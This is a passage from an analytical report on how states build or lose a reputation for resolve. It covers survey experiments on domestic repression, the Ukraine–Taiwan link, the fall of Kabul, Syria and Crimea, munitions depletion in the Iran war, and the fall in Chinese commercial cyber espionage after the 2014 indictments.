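where p is the chance of winning and θ is salience, with an international crisis counting as 1. With p at one half, an international crisis gives one third. A domestic choice that matters four times as much gives two thirds, because fewer leaders think it worth bluffing over something so important. In both cases the leaders who backed down would not fight at all, so the domestic choice tells the challenger twice as much.

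In practice the costs may not match. With these figures, the domestic choice is as informative as the international crisis if the chance of a match is about 52 per cent. A challenger can therefore learn as much from a domestic choice as from a past war, even though the domestic choice is less like the next war.

Each condition can partly make up for weakness in the other, but each also has a minimum. Suppose the challenger will hold back only if it thinks the chance of resistance is above 30 per cent. Knowing nothing about the leader, it estimates the chance at 25 per cent and makes the threat. For a domestic choice to change that decision, the domestic matter must be at least 0.86 times as important as an international crisis, even if the costs are sure to match. If it is less important, so many leaders will be bluffing that the estimate stays below 30 per cent. There must also be at least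 a 7 per cent chance that the costs match, however important the matter is. Goldfien and colleagues conclude that a choice below either threshold will not affect the leader's reputation. This rule applies to any domestic choice, including how seriously a government takes security at its AI labs, but the thresholds depend on the numbers in each case.

### Protests, coups and speeches

The model cannot show which real choices pass the thresholds, so Goldfien and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on 1,878 Americans in June 2021. Respondents read about Arcadia, an invented, undemocratic regional power with a civilian ruler, strong courts and an influential parliament. Arcadia had sometimes acted as though it owned the Topaz Sea, an important trade route. The United States was considering a naval blockade to keep every navy out of the sea, and some people feared Arcadia would send its fleet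 to occupy it.

Each respondent then read about five possible leaders of Arcadia and rated how likely each was to send the navy. The descriptions varied five things at random:

- whether the leader had taken power in a coup or by appointment;
- whether the leader had ordered police to repress protests or let them go ahead;
- whether the leader had refused to compromise on a major domestic policy;
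- whether the leader had gone ahead with a controversial speech at a university or cancelled it;
- whether the leader had fought or backed down in an earlier international crisis.

A second experiment, on 486 people in January 2022, replaced Arcadia with China a few years in the future, the Topaz Sea with the South China Sea, the past crisis with a border dispute with India, and the coup with a response to a terrorist attack. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that a respondent thought the leader was likely to use force, compared with a leader who had taken the milder course.

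| What the leader had done | Arcadia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fought in a past international crisis | 26 | 25 |
| Repressed protests | 24 | 15 |
| Burned down a village thought to harbour terrorists | not included | 16 |
| Taken power in a coup | 11 | not included |
| Pursued terrorists within the law | not included | 7 |
| Refused to compromise on domestic policy | 7 | 5 |
| Given a controversial speech | 2 | 3 (not statistically significant) |

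In the Arcadian experiment, repressing protests improved a leader's reputation about as much as fighting abroad did. The estimated advantage for fighting abroad was about 2 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point advantage for repression to a 5-point advantage for fighting abroad. When Goldfien and colleagues used the full six-point scale of answers instead of dividing leaders into likely and unlikely to fight, repression had a slightly larger effect.

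The *Appendix to “The Domestic Sources of International Reputation”* gives the baseline for these effects. In about 22 per cent of cases, respondents thought an Arcadian leader who had taken the milder course every time was likely to use force. Adding the effects to this baseline gives about 46 per cent for a leader who had backed down abroad but repressed protests, about 48 per cent for one who had fought abroad but tolerated protests, and more than 90 per cent for one who had stood firm on all five occasions.

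Goldfien and colleagues also added up the effects of the coup, the repression and the hard bargaining, and found that the total was significantly larger than the effect of the past crisis. This matters because leaders face domestic choices much more often than international crises. The average country has faced an international crisis about once every 11 years since the Second World War, while the average leader has to respond to a protest every 1.4 years. A new leader may have no international record.

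The speech was an example of a choice below the thresholds, so it was expected to have no effect. It had a small but statistically significant effect on the two-way measure and none on the six-point scale. An effect of 2 points would seldom change a challenger's decision.

### Weaker results for China

In the China experiment, no domestic choice clearly had as large an effect as a past international crisis. On the two-way measure, the burned village and the repressed protests each had about two-thirds of the effect of fighting India. On the six-point scale, the figure was about 80 per cent, and the difference between the burned village and the past crisis just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). But the three strongest domestic choices together again had a larger effect than the crisis.

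Goldfien and colleagues attribute the weaker results to context, such as the size of the protests or how often a country has had them. Respondents may also have already expected a Chinese leader to repress protests, so learning of the repression gave them less new information. The effect of the past crisis hardly changed between the two experiments, so respondents had not simply made up their minds about China in advance.

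The China experiment gave more direct support for the two conditions. Respondents rated how much each choice mattered to a leader and how closely its costs resembled those of war, and the choices with the highest ratings had the largest effects. They considered the response to a terrorist attack more important to the leader than an international crisis. Burning a village had more than twice the effect of lawful police work, although both were responses to the same attack and so mattered about equally to the leader. Goldfien and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity to war has its own effect.

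But a leader who burns villages is also cruel, and respondents may simply have expected a cruel leader to be violent abroad. One respondent wrote that the Arcadian ruler had "no compassion". In another question, respondents thought that executing a sister over a personal quarrel was more informative about a leader's resolve than two decades in the military. Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes willingness to bear losses from willingness to inflict violence. Repression is good evidence that a leader will inflict violence, but much poorer evidence that the leader would keep fighting while losing soldiers and ships.

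The non-violent choices had modest effects in both experiments, and the effect of hard bargaining was 5 to 7 points. Reagan's dispute with the air traffic controllers was more like hard bargaining than like shooting protesters, so any gain in his reputation was probably about that size.

Mild conduct at home can also lower estimates of a leader's resolve. When Khrushchev began to dismantle Stalin's legacy, the American embassy in Moscow took it as a sign that the new leaders saw no advantage in a modern war and would compete under "more sensible" rules. Goldfien and colleagues count this as a loss of reputation for resolve. If so, the loss was brief, since Soviet credibility rose during the Berlin crises.

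### Beliefs about beliefs

Besides drawing conclusions from the other's record, each side in a crisis has to consider what the other believes. Before the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet nuclear strength, and American talk of a "missile gap" persuaded him that Washington believed him. He raised the tension over Berlin, assuming the Americans thought they were behind. The Americans knew they were not, and made sure he found out by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. He backed down after learning this.

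In *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021) explain how a reputation for resolve can reinforce itself. If state A stood firm in the past, state B thinks it more resolved. A realises this and expects B to give way, which makes A readier to stand firm again. B anticipates this and becomes readier to give way, and so on. The researchers ran a survey experiment on what they call quasi-elites to separate B's first impression from the later rounds, in which each side reasons about what the other believes. The later rounds accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the total effect of past behaviour on A's perceived resolve.

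This may help explain why leaders worry so much about reputations that seldom appear in the records. A government has reason to worry if it expects its rival to see a past retreat as a sign of the government's character and grow bolder, even if the government itself doesn't see it that way. So how the rival learned of the retreat should also matter. If B discovers A's old retreat by spying and A doesn't know that B knows, B may still think less of A, but A has no reason to lose confidence, so the later rounds never start.

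A country can lose its reputation for resolve by fighting as well as by retreating. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz used survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistics, and historical cases to study countries that fight for the sake of reputation. He found that fighting can produce a backlash among the public and leaders, which he calls war weariness. Rivals notice it and conclude that the country will avoid the next war. The backlash is more likely when the war is meant to overthrow a government, involves few of the country's security interests, takes many lives and a lot of money, or ends in defeat.

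Somalia illustrates the danger of committing to stay and then leaving. After 18 American soldiers died there in October 1993, President Bill Clinton sent more troops and warned that leaving under fire would make it "open season on Americans". The United States eventually withdrew, and in 1996 Osama bin Laden cited the withdrawal as proof of American weakness. An earlier departure might have attracted less attention.

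Schwartz's argument is partly about reputation and partly about a country's present condition. Press could accept a rival's observation that the public is exhausted as evidence about what the country will do now. But the damage may not extend to the country's other commitments. Vietnam met at least three of Schwartz's conditions, yet Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not conclude from it that the United States would abandon Europe.

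### From answers to decisions

Respondents in these experiments get the relevant facts in a few lines, and in the first study by Renshon and colleagues, 82 per cent could repeat all four of the facts that varied. A foreign ministry, by contrast, has to pick an old retreat out of many other events and decide whether it was a retreat at all. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Chinese threats, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and rehearsed a blockade. As Chubb and colleagues describe, some foreign observers took this as proof of resolve, while others noticed that China had not carried out its threats. Survey respondents who are told that a country "backed down" don't have to decide whether it did, although real observers disagree about this and much of Mercer's theory depends on it.

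A single fact can also suggest others. Someone who reads that a country backed down may assume that it is poor or badly led, and the measured effect of backing down will then include the effect of those assumptions. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the other facts, as they do in conjoint experiments and long scenarios, but they can't list everything a reader might imagine.

Most of the respondents are ordinary citizens, and most of those are American, but elites may respond in much the same way. Goldfien and colleagues cite Kertzer's review of 48 experiments run on both elites and the public. In 88 per cent of 162 comparisons, the two groups' responses were statistically indistinguishable. The Arcadian results also held among respondents with high incomes or advanced degrees. Still, highly educated Americans are a poor substitute for Chinese generals, and governments usually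 decide in groups. Chubb and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups estimated an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals did. If cabinets and military staffs behave the same way, they may be slower than individual respondents to see weakness.

Survey respondents also don't have to act on their opinions or suffer for being wrong. The experiments on Afghanistan, Ukraine and Taiwan share this limit. A lower estimate of resolve leads to a challenge only if it falls below the point at which a challenge becomes worthwhile. In the example used for Schelling's argument, the challenger started from an estimate of 50 per cent and acted below 40. An 11.1-point drop, like the one Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found for a retreat by the current leader, would lower the estimate to 38.9 per cent, and the challenger would act. The 9.1-point drop for another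 leader's retreat would leave it at 40.9 per cent, and the challenger would not act.

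## Whether a retreat in one place changes behaviour in another

In June 2023 the presidential candidate Nikki Haley argued that Ukraine's ability to defend itself against Russia helped deter China from invading Taiwan. The American Security Project's *Why American Credibility on Taiwan is at Stake in Ukraine* agreed with her. Truman had said much the same about Korea. Such claims connect two disputes in different regions, often with different opponents, and are about what a rival will do as well as what it will think.

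Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, divide the claim into three steps:

1. A country's response to one crisis leads a new challenger to reassess that country's resolve.
2. The challenger uses the new assessment to predict how the country would behave in a different crisis.
3. Because of that prediction, the challenger changes what it wants to do.

The effect can shrink at any of these steps. In the last section's example, an 11.1-point drop took a challenger's estimate that the defender would stand firm from 50 per cent to just under 40, low enough for it to mount a challenge. If only half of that drop carries over to a different dispute, the estimate falls to about 44.5 per cent and the challenger does not act, so nobody could tell from its behaviour that its estimate had fallen.

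### Chinese opinion after the invasion of Ukraine

Myrick and Wang tested the three steps with a survey experiment in China in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. A weak American response to Russia lowered respondents' opinion of American resolve, as politicians fear, but it did not change their attitudes toward Taiwan or the policy they wanted.

In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) found that news can shift Chinese opinion on Taiwan. They surveyed 4,008 people in China in June 2022 and another 3,193 in June 2023. Some read an excerpt about the invasion from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, while a comparison group read one about a Chinese festival. Other groups read about the invasion and about Western economic measures against Russia or Western military aid to Ukraine.

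In 2022, slightly less than half of the festival readers supported using force against Taiwan. Support was more than eight percentage points higher among people who read only about the invasion. A year later, support among festival readers was about 57 per cent, and it was again about eight points higher among those who read only about the invasion. The effect on support for military force in general was less consistent, and in 2023 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

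News of Western military aid removed most of the increase in support for military action against Taiwan in 2022 and some of it in 2023. Economic measures did less. In the 2023 survey, Aksoy and colleagues asked separately about an invasion and about military coercion, such as a limited campaign on Taiwan's outskirts. Military aid offset the rise in support for an invasion but made little difference to the rise in support for coercion. If Chinese leaders reacted in the same way, Western firmness in Ukraine might lead them to coerce Taiwan rather than invade it.

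One more group in the 2022 survey complicates this apparent support for Haley's argument. These respondents read about the invasion and were told that the West had *not* taken military action. If people judge America by its resolve, support for force should have risen most in this group. The table gives the increase in support for force against Taiwan, on a five-point scale, compared with people who read about the festival. The figures come from the *Appendix for “Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War”*, in which Aksoy and colleagues weighted the answers to match China's internet users.

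| What respondents read | June 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The invasion and Western economic measures | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| The invasion and Western military measures | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| The invasion and the lack of Western military measures | 0.03 | not included |

In 2022 it made almost no difference whether people read that the West had acted or had not. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that even news of inaction may have reminded respondents how powerful Western armies are. If so, respondents were thinking about Western strength, as Press would expect, and the drop in the military-aid group may have had little to do with resolve. The weighted 2023 figures raise a further doubt, because people who read about military aid were still noticeably more willing to use force than people who read about the festival.

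Respondents' other answers also help to explain why the invasion made them more willing to use force. They became more pessimistic about settling disputes peacefully, more inclined to think force morally acceptable and more confident of military success. Their views of the costs of war explained less than 5 per cent of the effect. Respondents could change their minds in these ways without forming any opinion of American resolve. Truman argued that aggressors learn both that defenders lack will and that conquest is worthwhile, and these respondents may have learned mainly the second lesson. They had some reason to, since in 2023 they rated the Russian army's performance at 7.4 out of 10, even though the war was at a stalemate.

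The festival story may have exaggerated the effect by putting its readers in a peaceful mood, though by Aksoy and colleagues' calculations the main findings hold unless this happened to more than half of those readers. A more serious problem is that the respondents were ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether to invade. Aksoy and colleagues reply that even the Chinese Communist Party has to worry about looking weak at home, and they point to public anger at the army's mild response when Pelosi visited Taiwan. That is a reason to think public opinion puts pressure on Chinese leaders, but it is little evidence of how those leaders judge the United States.

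Chinese specialists compare Ukraine with Taiwan. CSIS's *Can the U.S. Deter China?* introduces an article by a Chinese analyst who thought that Washington was punishing Russia partly to change Beijing's calculations about taking Taiwan by force. He also thought that everyone with a stake in Taiwan's future was drawing lessons from the war in Ukraine. The article is good evidence that people whose job is to advise or inform make the comparison, but it doesn't show that Beijing changed its policy because of the war.

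Chinese conduct since 2022 does not settle the question either. William & Mary's *Does Ukraine Offer Lessons for Taiwan?* describes a survey taken just after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which more than 70 per cent of international relations scholars expected no Chinese attack on Taiwan in the coming year. None came. But pressure on the island has grown, and at the end of December 2025 China held what *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* describes as its largest drills around Taiwan to date. China's forces also grew over those years, so it might have held bigger drills whatever it thought of American resolve.

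### How the fall of Kabul looked from abroad

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan is a better test of how people interpret a retreat, because nobody disputes that the United States left and its enemy won. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, while American forces were still evacuating people from the airport.

Gallup happened to be interviewing people around the world when the city fell. *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) compares answers from before and after that day, using 17,258 people in 24 countries interviewed within 30 days of it. Approval of American leadership was about seven points lower in the later interviews, partly because Gallup had reached different countries at different times. Within the same country, the drop was about three points, or 4.7 after also allowing for existing trends.

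Many commentators had predicted that Russia and China would gain what America lost, but approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise.

Gallup asked whether people approved of the job America's leaders were doing, so the 4.7-point fall doesn't measure a loss of deterrence. Someone might have disapproved because the evacuation was chaotic, or because Washington had abandoned Afghans who trusted it, and still have believed that America would fight for Japan. Approval had also risen by 12 points when Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump in January 2021, and it would be odd to conclude that America's rivals had become more afraid of it. Myrick and Marble present approval as a measure of soft power, the ability to attract others without coercing them. The survey shows that Kabul hurt America's image, but not whether anyone revised an estimate of American resolve, which is only the first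 of the three steps.

Myrick and Marble cite survey experiments by Kim, Byun and Ko as the most direct evidence on this. Kim and colleagues asked Americans, South Koreans and Chinese about American commitments in East Asia, after reminding some of them of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Americans tended to think the withdrawal would damage their country's credibility in the region, but South Koreans and Chinese showed no such effect. When the reminder added that leaving Afghanistan might let the United States move forces to East Asia, South Koreans and Chinese became more confident that it would honour its commitments there.

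Americans worried that others would draw a lesson from the retreat, but those people did not draw it. Press noticed the same asymmetry among officials during the Cold War. The increase in confidence also counts against the popular claim, because the retreat did influence expectations in another region, but in the opposite direction. Supporters of the reputation argument can fairly answer that the added sentence was about military capability. A respondent could think Americans less resolute after Kabul and still expect more from them in Korea once more of their ships were nearby.

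Allies may not even see restraint as weakness. *Winning Hearts and Minds?* surveyed people in 24 countries and found that the United States' decision not to fight directly in Ukraine reassured them. Most governments would rather have an ally that will not drag them into a war with Russia. Mercer found much the same among the French in 1950.

In *Credibility Controversies* (2021), the defence analyst Evan Montgomery argued that commentators should worry less about America's reputation for resolve than about its reputation for military effectiveness. Fighting for nearly two decades with little progress had, if anything, shown stamina. But the United States had spent heavily on an Afghan army that collapsed and had failed to defeat a far weaker enemy, which could make others doubt how well its forces would perform against a serious rival. Montgomery also doubted the promised gains in Asia, because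 few troops were left in Afghanistan to move and continued counter-terrorism operations might keep ships and aircraft in the Middle East.

Doubts about a country's strength call for different remedies from doubts about its will. A president who fears looking timid can make a speech or send an aircraft carrier through a disputed strait. Montgomery thought neither would help much if rivals doubted a country's competence, and recommended realistic exercises and public demonstrations of new weapons instead.

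### The Syrian red line and Crimea

The same three steps help in judging claims about why particular wars began. One of the most common is that Obama's failure to enforce his red line in Syria led Vladimir Putin to seize Crimea from Ukraine. Senator John McCain made this argument in the *New York Times* in March 2014, writing that Assad had crossed the line and nothing had happened to him.

The timing is consistent with the idea that Obama's retreat in Syria influenced Russia's actions in Crimea. Obama put off air strikes at the end of August 2013 and in September accepted a Russian plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Russian soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament the following February. Russia was Assad's patron and negotiated the agreement, so Putin had a close view of Obama's reluctance to use force. Few settings would give a leader a better chance to learn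 from another crisis.

What Putin would have learned from the episode is less clear. Harvey and Mitton, who take reputation seriously, count it as a success for American threats because Assad gave up his declared chemical weapons. An observer who agreed with them would not have seen a retreat. McCain saw one, and Putin may have too, but we can't infer Putin's view from McCain's.

In a Russian television documentary broadcast in 2015, Putin said that he ordered work to begin on returning Crimea to Russia at the end of an all-night meeting on 22–23 February 2014, just after protests in Kyiv had driven out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. He also said that he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. If that is true, he had not assumed that the West would do nothing. In his speech on the annexation in March 2014, he complained that America was guided by "the rule of the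 gun" and warned that NATO's navy might have ended up in Sevastopol, the home of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A leader who had gambled on American timidity would be unlikely to say so in public, but the America Putin described was too ready to use force.

Russia's position in Crimea also made the seizure easy. Its troops were already stationed there, much of the population was sympathetic, and the United States had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine. Obama made this argument in 2016, telling *The Atlantic* that Ukraine mattered more to Russia than to the United States. He added that Putin had invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and a president, George W. Bush, who was widely seen as willing to use force.

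Georgia is a good answer to McCain, but it doesn't rule out a role for reputation. The United States did not fight for Georgia, another former Soviet republic on Russia's border, and a Russian planner in 2014 would have found that precedent far more relevant than Syria. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that retreats matter most when the next dispute is of the same kind. If Putin did learn from an American retreat, it was more likely the one in Georgia. Even that precedent may have mattered less than this suggests, since it was clear from geography that the United States would struggle to defend either Georgia or Ukraine.

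### Kabul and the invasion of Ukraine

Republican leaders made a similar argument about Kabul, saying that the rushed withdrawal had created a "perception of weakness" and so invited aggression. Alexandre Debs recounts this in his introduction to *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023). Senator Roger Wicker, whom Myrick and Marble quote, wrote that Putin "decided the American star was fading" and felt confident enough to attack.

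The best evidence for this is an interview that Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council and one of Putin's closest advisers, gave to *Izvestia* within days of Kabul's fall. He said that Afghanistan's status as a major American ally had not saved its government, and that America's supporters in Ukraine could expect the same. This covers the first two steps, because Patrushev drew a lesson about American loyalty and applied it to Ukraine, which Russia invaded six months later. But he also had an obvious reason to say it, which was to persuade Ukrainians that nobody would help them.

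Rivals often gloat over American embarrassments without going further, so gloating alone is weak evidence that they will change their behaviour. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) examined how eight of America's rivals, including Russia, China and Iran, behaved after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Their hostility toward the United States rose slightly for no more than two weeks, mostly in the form of statements mocking American democracy. The study also found that news reports about America's political divisions did not lead 2,046 Chinese adults to favour a more assertive foreign policy.

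The timing also weakens the Republican argument. Before Kabul fell, Russia had already massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and Putin had published a long essay in July claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In February 2020, Trump's administration had agreed to leave Afghanistan, so Russia could have anticipated the departure, but not the chaos that critics blamed for the damage. At most, the chaos could have encouraged Putin to carry out a plan he was already considering.

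Russian planners had a much more direct source of information about American intentions than the evacuation of Kabul. In December 2021, Biden said publicly that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The evacuation may have made this statement easier to believe, but it was already credible because Ukraine was outside NATO and bordered a nuclear power.

Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), the subject of the roundtable, gives the Republican argument some support. She finds that a leader's early words and actions shape their reputation most, because observers know least about the leader then, and that the reputation is hard to change afterwards. Kabul fell in Biden's seventh month as president, but Debs wonders whether the finding applies to someone who had already spent decades in Washington. John F. Kennedy feared that his early failures at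 the Bay of Pigs and in Vienna had made him look weak to Khrushchev, who then put missiles in Cuba. But Kennedy was much less familiar to the Soviets than Biden was to Putin.

Montgomery's distinction suggests a more plausible connection. Russia seems to have expected Ukraine's government to collapse quickly. The United States had been training Ukrainian soldiers, and the Afghan army it had trained had just collapsed quickly. If the comparison encouraged Putin, it was because he doubted that America's partners could fight, and it would have encouraged him just as much if he had thought Americans perfectly resolute.

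Both stories are possible. But until historians can read what Putin and his advisers said in private, the evidence supports at most the claim that Syria or Kabul added a little to his confidence. His interest in Ukraine and his local military advantage explain the rest of his behaviour fairly easily, and he would have had both even if Obama had bombed Damascus or Biden had stayed in Afghanistan.

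### When standing firm uses up strength

A state that fights in one place to protect its interests in another, as the popular claim suggests it should, may use up forces it needs elsewhere, even if its reputation improves. The American war with Iran in 2026 is a recent example. By June the two governments had signed a memorandum to end the conflict, and critics said its terms made the United States look weak. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) replied that the war had already done more serious damage by depleting key munitions enough to limit American operations against China and by angering European allies whom Washington had not consulted.

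The article draws on a question its author put to former American foreign policy officials and international relations scholars in the winter of 2022–23. They ranked five ways of deterring China from attacking American interests, from 5 (most effective) to 1 (least effective). One option, standing firm in disputes with other countries, was worded in one of three ways, chosen at random. The table compares its average rank with that of having the conventional forces to deny China a rapid success.

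| What the question said about standing firm | Standing firm: officials | Standing firm: scholars | Conventional forces: officials | Conventional forces: scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| It would enhance America's reputation for resolve | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| It would be done even if it weakened those forces | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Mentioning reputation did not make the option more popular, and mentioning the damage to America's forces lowered its rank in both surveys. Strengthening alliances ranked between 3.2 and 3.5 throughout, close to conventional forces.

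The groups were small, with 30 to 38 officials and 73 to 92 scholars for each version. If individual ranks were spread fairly evenly from 1 to 5, chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in 13 in each survey. The drop is more believable because it appeared in both surveys, but the exact figures are unreliable. The respondents were also Americans guessing what would deter China. They answered before the Iran war, so they were not defending positions they had already taken on it.

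The inequality used earlier for theft shows why the trade-off can go wrong. With a prize worth 100, a response costing 60, an attempt costing 5 and both probabilities at one half, the rival expected to gain 15. Now suppose that the defender fights a war somewhere else. The rival becomes more convinced of its resolve and raises the chance of a response to 0.6. But the defender has also fired off many of its missiles, so the rival raises its own chance of success to 0.6. The expected gain becomes

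(0.6 × 100) − (0.6 × 60) − 5 = 19.

The defender has a better reputation but is also a more attractive target. With these figures, a one-point rise in the rival's chance of success matters more than a one-point rise in the chance of a response, because the rival would gain more from the prize than it would lose from a response. The result would be different if the war had used up few weapons, or if the rival had at first thought a response very unlikely and the war had greatly raised its estimate.

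Duck of Minerva concludes that renewing the war to impress other countries would be the worst course, and recommends consulting allies and reducing operations elsewhere while the United States rebuilds its stocks. The author clearly prefers a more restrained foreign policy, and the article does not try to measure what China learned from America's willingness to attack Iran. The depletion of munitions is easier to establish, and Chinese planners can count missiles without having to judge America's character. But a government can also show some firmness by expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions, which use up nothing it would need in a war over Taiwan.

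## What followed when states answered cyber theft weakly or firmly

The United States has used indictments and the threat of sanctions against China over cyber theft. At other times it has done little more than complain about such theft. These cases resemble the theft of an AI model more closely than a border dispute does, because the intruder copies information, often without the owner noticing.

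### Two explanations for repeated intrusions

On 29 September 2015, Senator John McCain opened a hearing on computer security by saying that America's adversaries saw its responses as "timid and ineffectual". Several witnesses partly agreed, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016). Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, had recently said that states were willing to do more because they saw "little price to pay". McCain repeated his argument at a January 2017 hearing on Russian hacking, *Intel Chiefs Testify On Russian Hack*, saying that this "appearance of weakness has been provocative".

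Rogers was talking about the penalty for hacking, which a government can raise without changing anyone's opinion of its character. Senator Kelly Ayotte made a broader claim. She thought China would see the mild response to hacking, along with the American reluctance to sail within 12 nautical miles of the artificial islands it was building, and conclude that it could do much as it pleased. Like Truman's argument about Korea, her argument assumes that a rival applies what it learns from one kind of dispute to another.

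Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett offer a different explanation in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They hold that most intruders exploit weaknesses rather than try to coerce anyone, so theories of deterrence can neither explain most of what states do in computer networks nor help manage it. Lawfare describes their starting point as "constant contact". Networks always connect states to one another, so a state can look for openings every day without first starting a dispute.

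In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) contrasts computer networks with nuclear weapons, where a country's security "rests in the mind of your adversary". He thinks security in networks depends on continually exploiting openings through faits accomplis, which are gains an intruder has already made by the time the victim can react. The victim receives no demand it could refuse, so it never visibly backs down. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, recommends that a state anticipate how others will exploit its weaknesses while it exploits theirs. The American military adopted a version of this approach in 2018.

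The two explanations predict different things.

| | If intruders are judging resolve | If intruders are exploiting openings |
|---|---|---|
| After a firm response | Intrusions fall, even where security has not improved | Intrusions continue until security improves |
| After a muted response | Intrusions increase, and the rival becomes bolder on other issues | Intrusions continue at about the same rate, and nothing changes elsewhere |
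| Choice of victims | Countries that have responded weakly before | Anyone with valuable information and poor security |

A fall in intrusions after a firm response would not prove that reputation matters. The intruder might believe this particular threat because it comes from a powerful country with a lot at stake, as Press would expect.

### The indictments and the Obama-Xi agreement

On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing secrets from American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. It had never before charged another government's personnel with commercial hacking. The officers were unlikely to face trial, but in April 2015 President Obama made a more serious threat by authorising sanctions on foreign hackers. That September, a week before Xi Jinping's state visit, he told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show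 China that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

On 25 September, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about hacking and to meet at least twice a year. The agreement specified no penalties. When McCain asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether he was optimistic about it, Clapper said no.

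Chinese commercial hacking did fall, at least for a while. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) put the monthly figure at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall in two years. American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise. One Lawfare writer who had been sceptical of the agreement acknowledged FireEye's findings.

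The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The timing fits the indictments better. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment.

The improvement lasted between two and four years, depending on the measure. *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) reports significantly less Chinese spying on the United States in 2016, based on a dataset of state-sponsored incidents. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) dates the breakdown of the agreement to late 2018. Even during the lull, 13 Chinese groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, though in several cases FireEye did not see them take any data.

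These figures come from FireEye's own customers and sensors, so stealthier intrusions could look like fewer intrusions. The monthly figures also appear to include every intrusion still active that month, however long ago it began. If so, they would fall when companies got better at evicting intruders, even if just as many were getting in.

### Reorganisation in China

Xi was changing China's military and its hacking units during the same years, which might explain the fall even without American pressure. He was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have included soldiers hacking companies for private profit. In February 2014, three months before the indictments, he put himself in charge of a new body overseeing internet security. On 31 December 2015, he placed the military's network operations under a new Strategic Support Force.

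The new force came too late to have started the fall but may have prolonged it. The anti-corruption campaign was under way by January 2013, well over a year before the fall began. The May 2014 indictments came closer to the start of the fall than either, but that timing is weak evidence because so much else was changing.

The location of the intrusions favours the Chinese explanation. About 30 per cent of FireEye's 262 intrusions were outside the United States. If the same was true in April 2014, about 21 of the 70 active intrusions were abroad. If American pressure had ended every intrusion in the United States and none elsewhere, those 21 would have remained, but fewer than five intrusions were active two years later. Hacking must therefore also have fallen in countries that had not indicted Chinese officers. American pressure could still have caused this wider fall if Beijing responded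 by restraining units that hacked companies everywhere.

FireEye concluded that Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed. According to MIT Technology Review, some officials in the Obama administration treated the fall as proof that their approach had worked. They may have been partly right, but two years of figures for one country can't show how much credit they deserve.

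The episode fits persistence theory poorly, whichever explanation is right. American networks did not become secure enough in two years to account for a nine-tenths drop in intrusions, and FireEye found that the remaining groups were still successful, so someone in China evidently decided to exploit fewer openings. Fischerkeller and colleagues could reply that China only changed what it was looking for, since it continued to spy on governments.

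It is also a problem for the senators' argument. According to McCain, the United States had responded to hacking with delay and symbolic gestures for years. If China had judged the sanctions threat by that record, it should have ignored the threat. But Clapper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the threat brought a Chinese minister to the United States. The indictments had changed the American record a little by then, but they had put nobody in prison. China more likely took the threat seriously because it exported a great deal to the United States and could see that Obama was under pressure to act. Khrushchev's threats over Berlin similarly became more credible even as he let his deadlines pass.

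### The stolen personnel records

In 2015, the US government discovered that intruders had copied records from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles background checks on federal employees. They took information on about 21 million people and some five million sets of fingerprints. According to IAPP, diplomatic concerns kept the Obama administration from publicly blaming China, although Director of National Intelligence James Clapper called it the top suspect.

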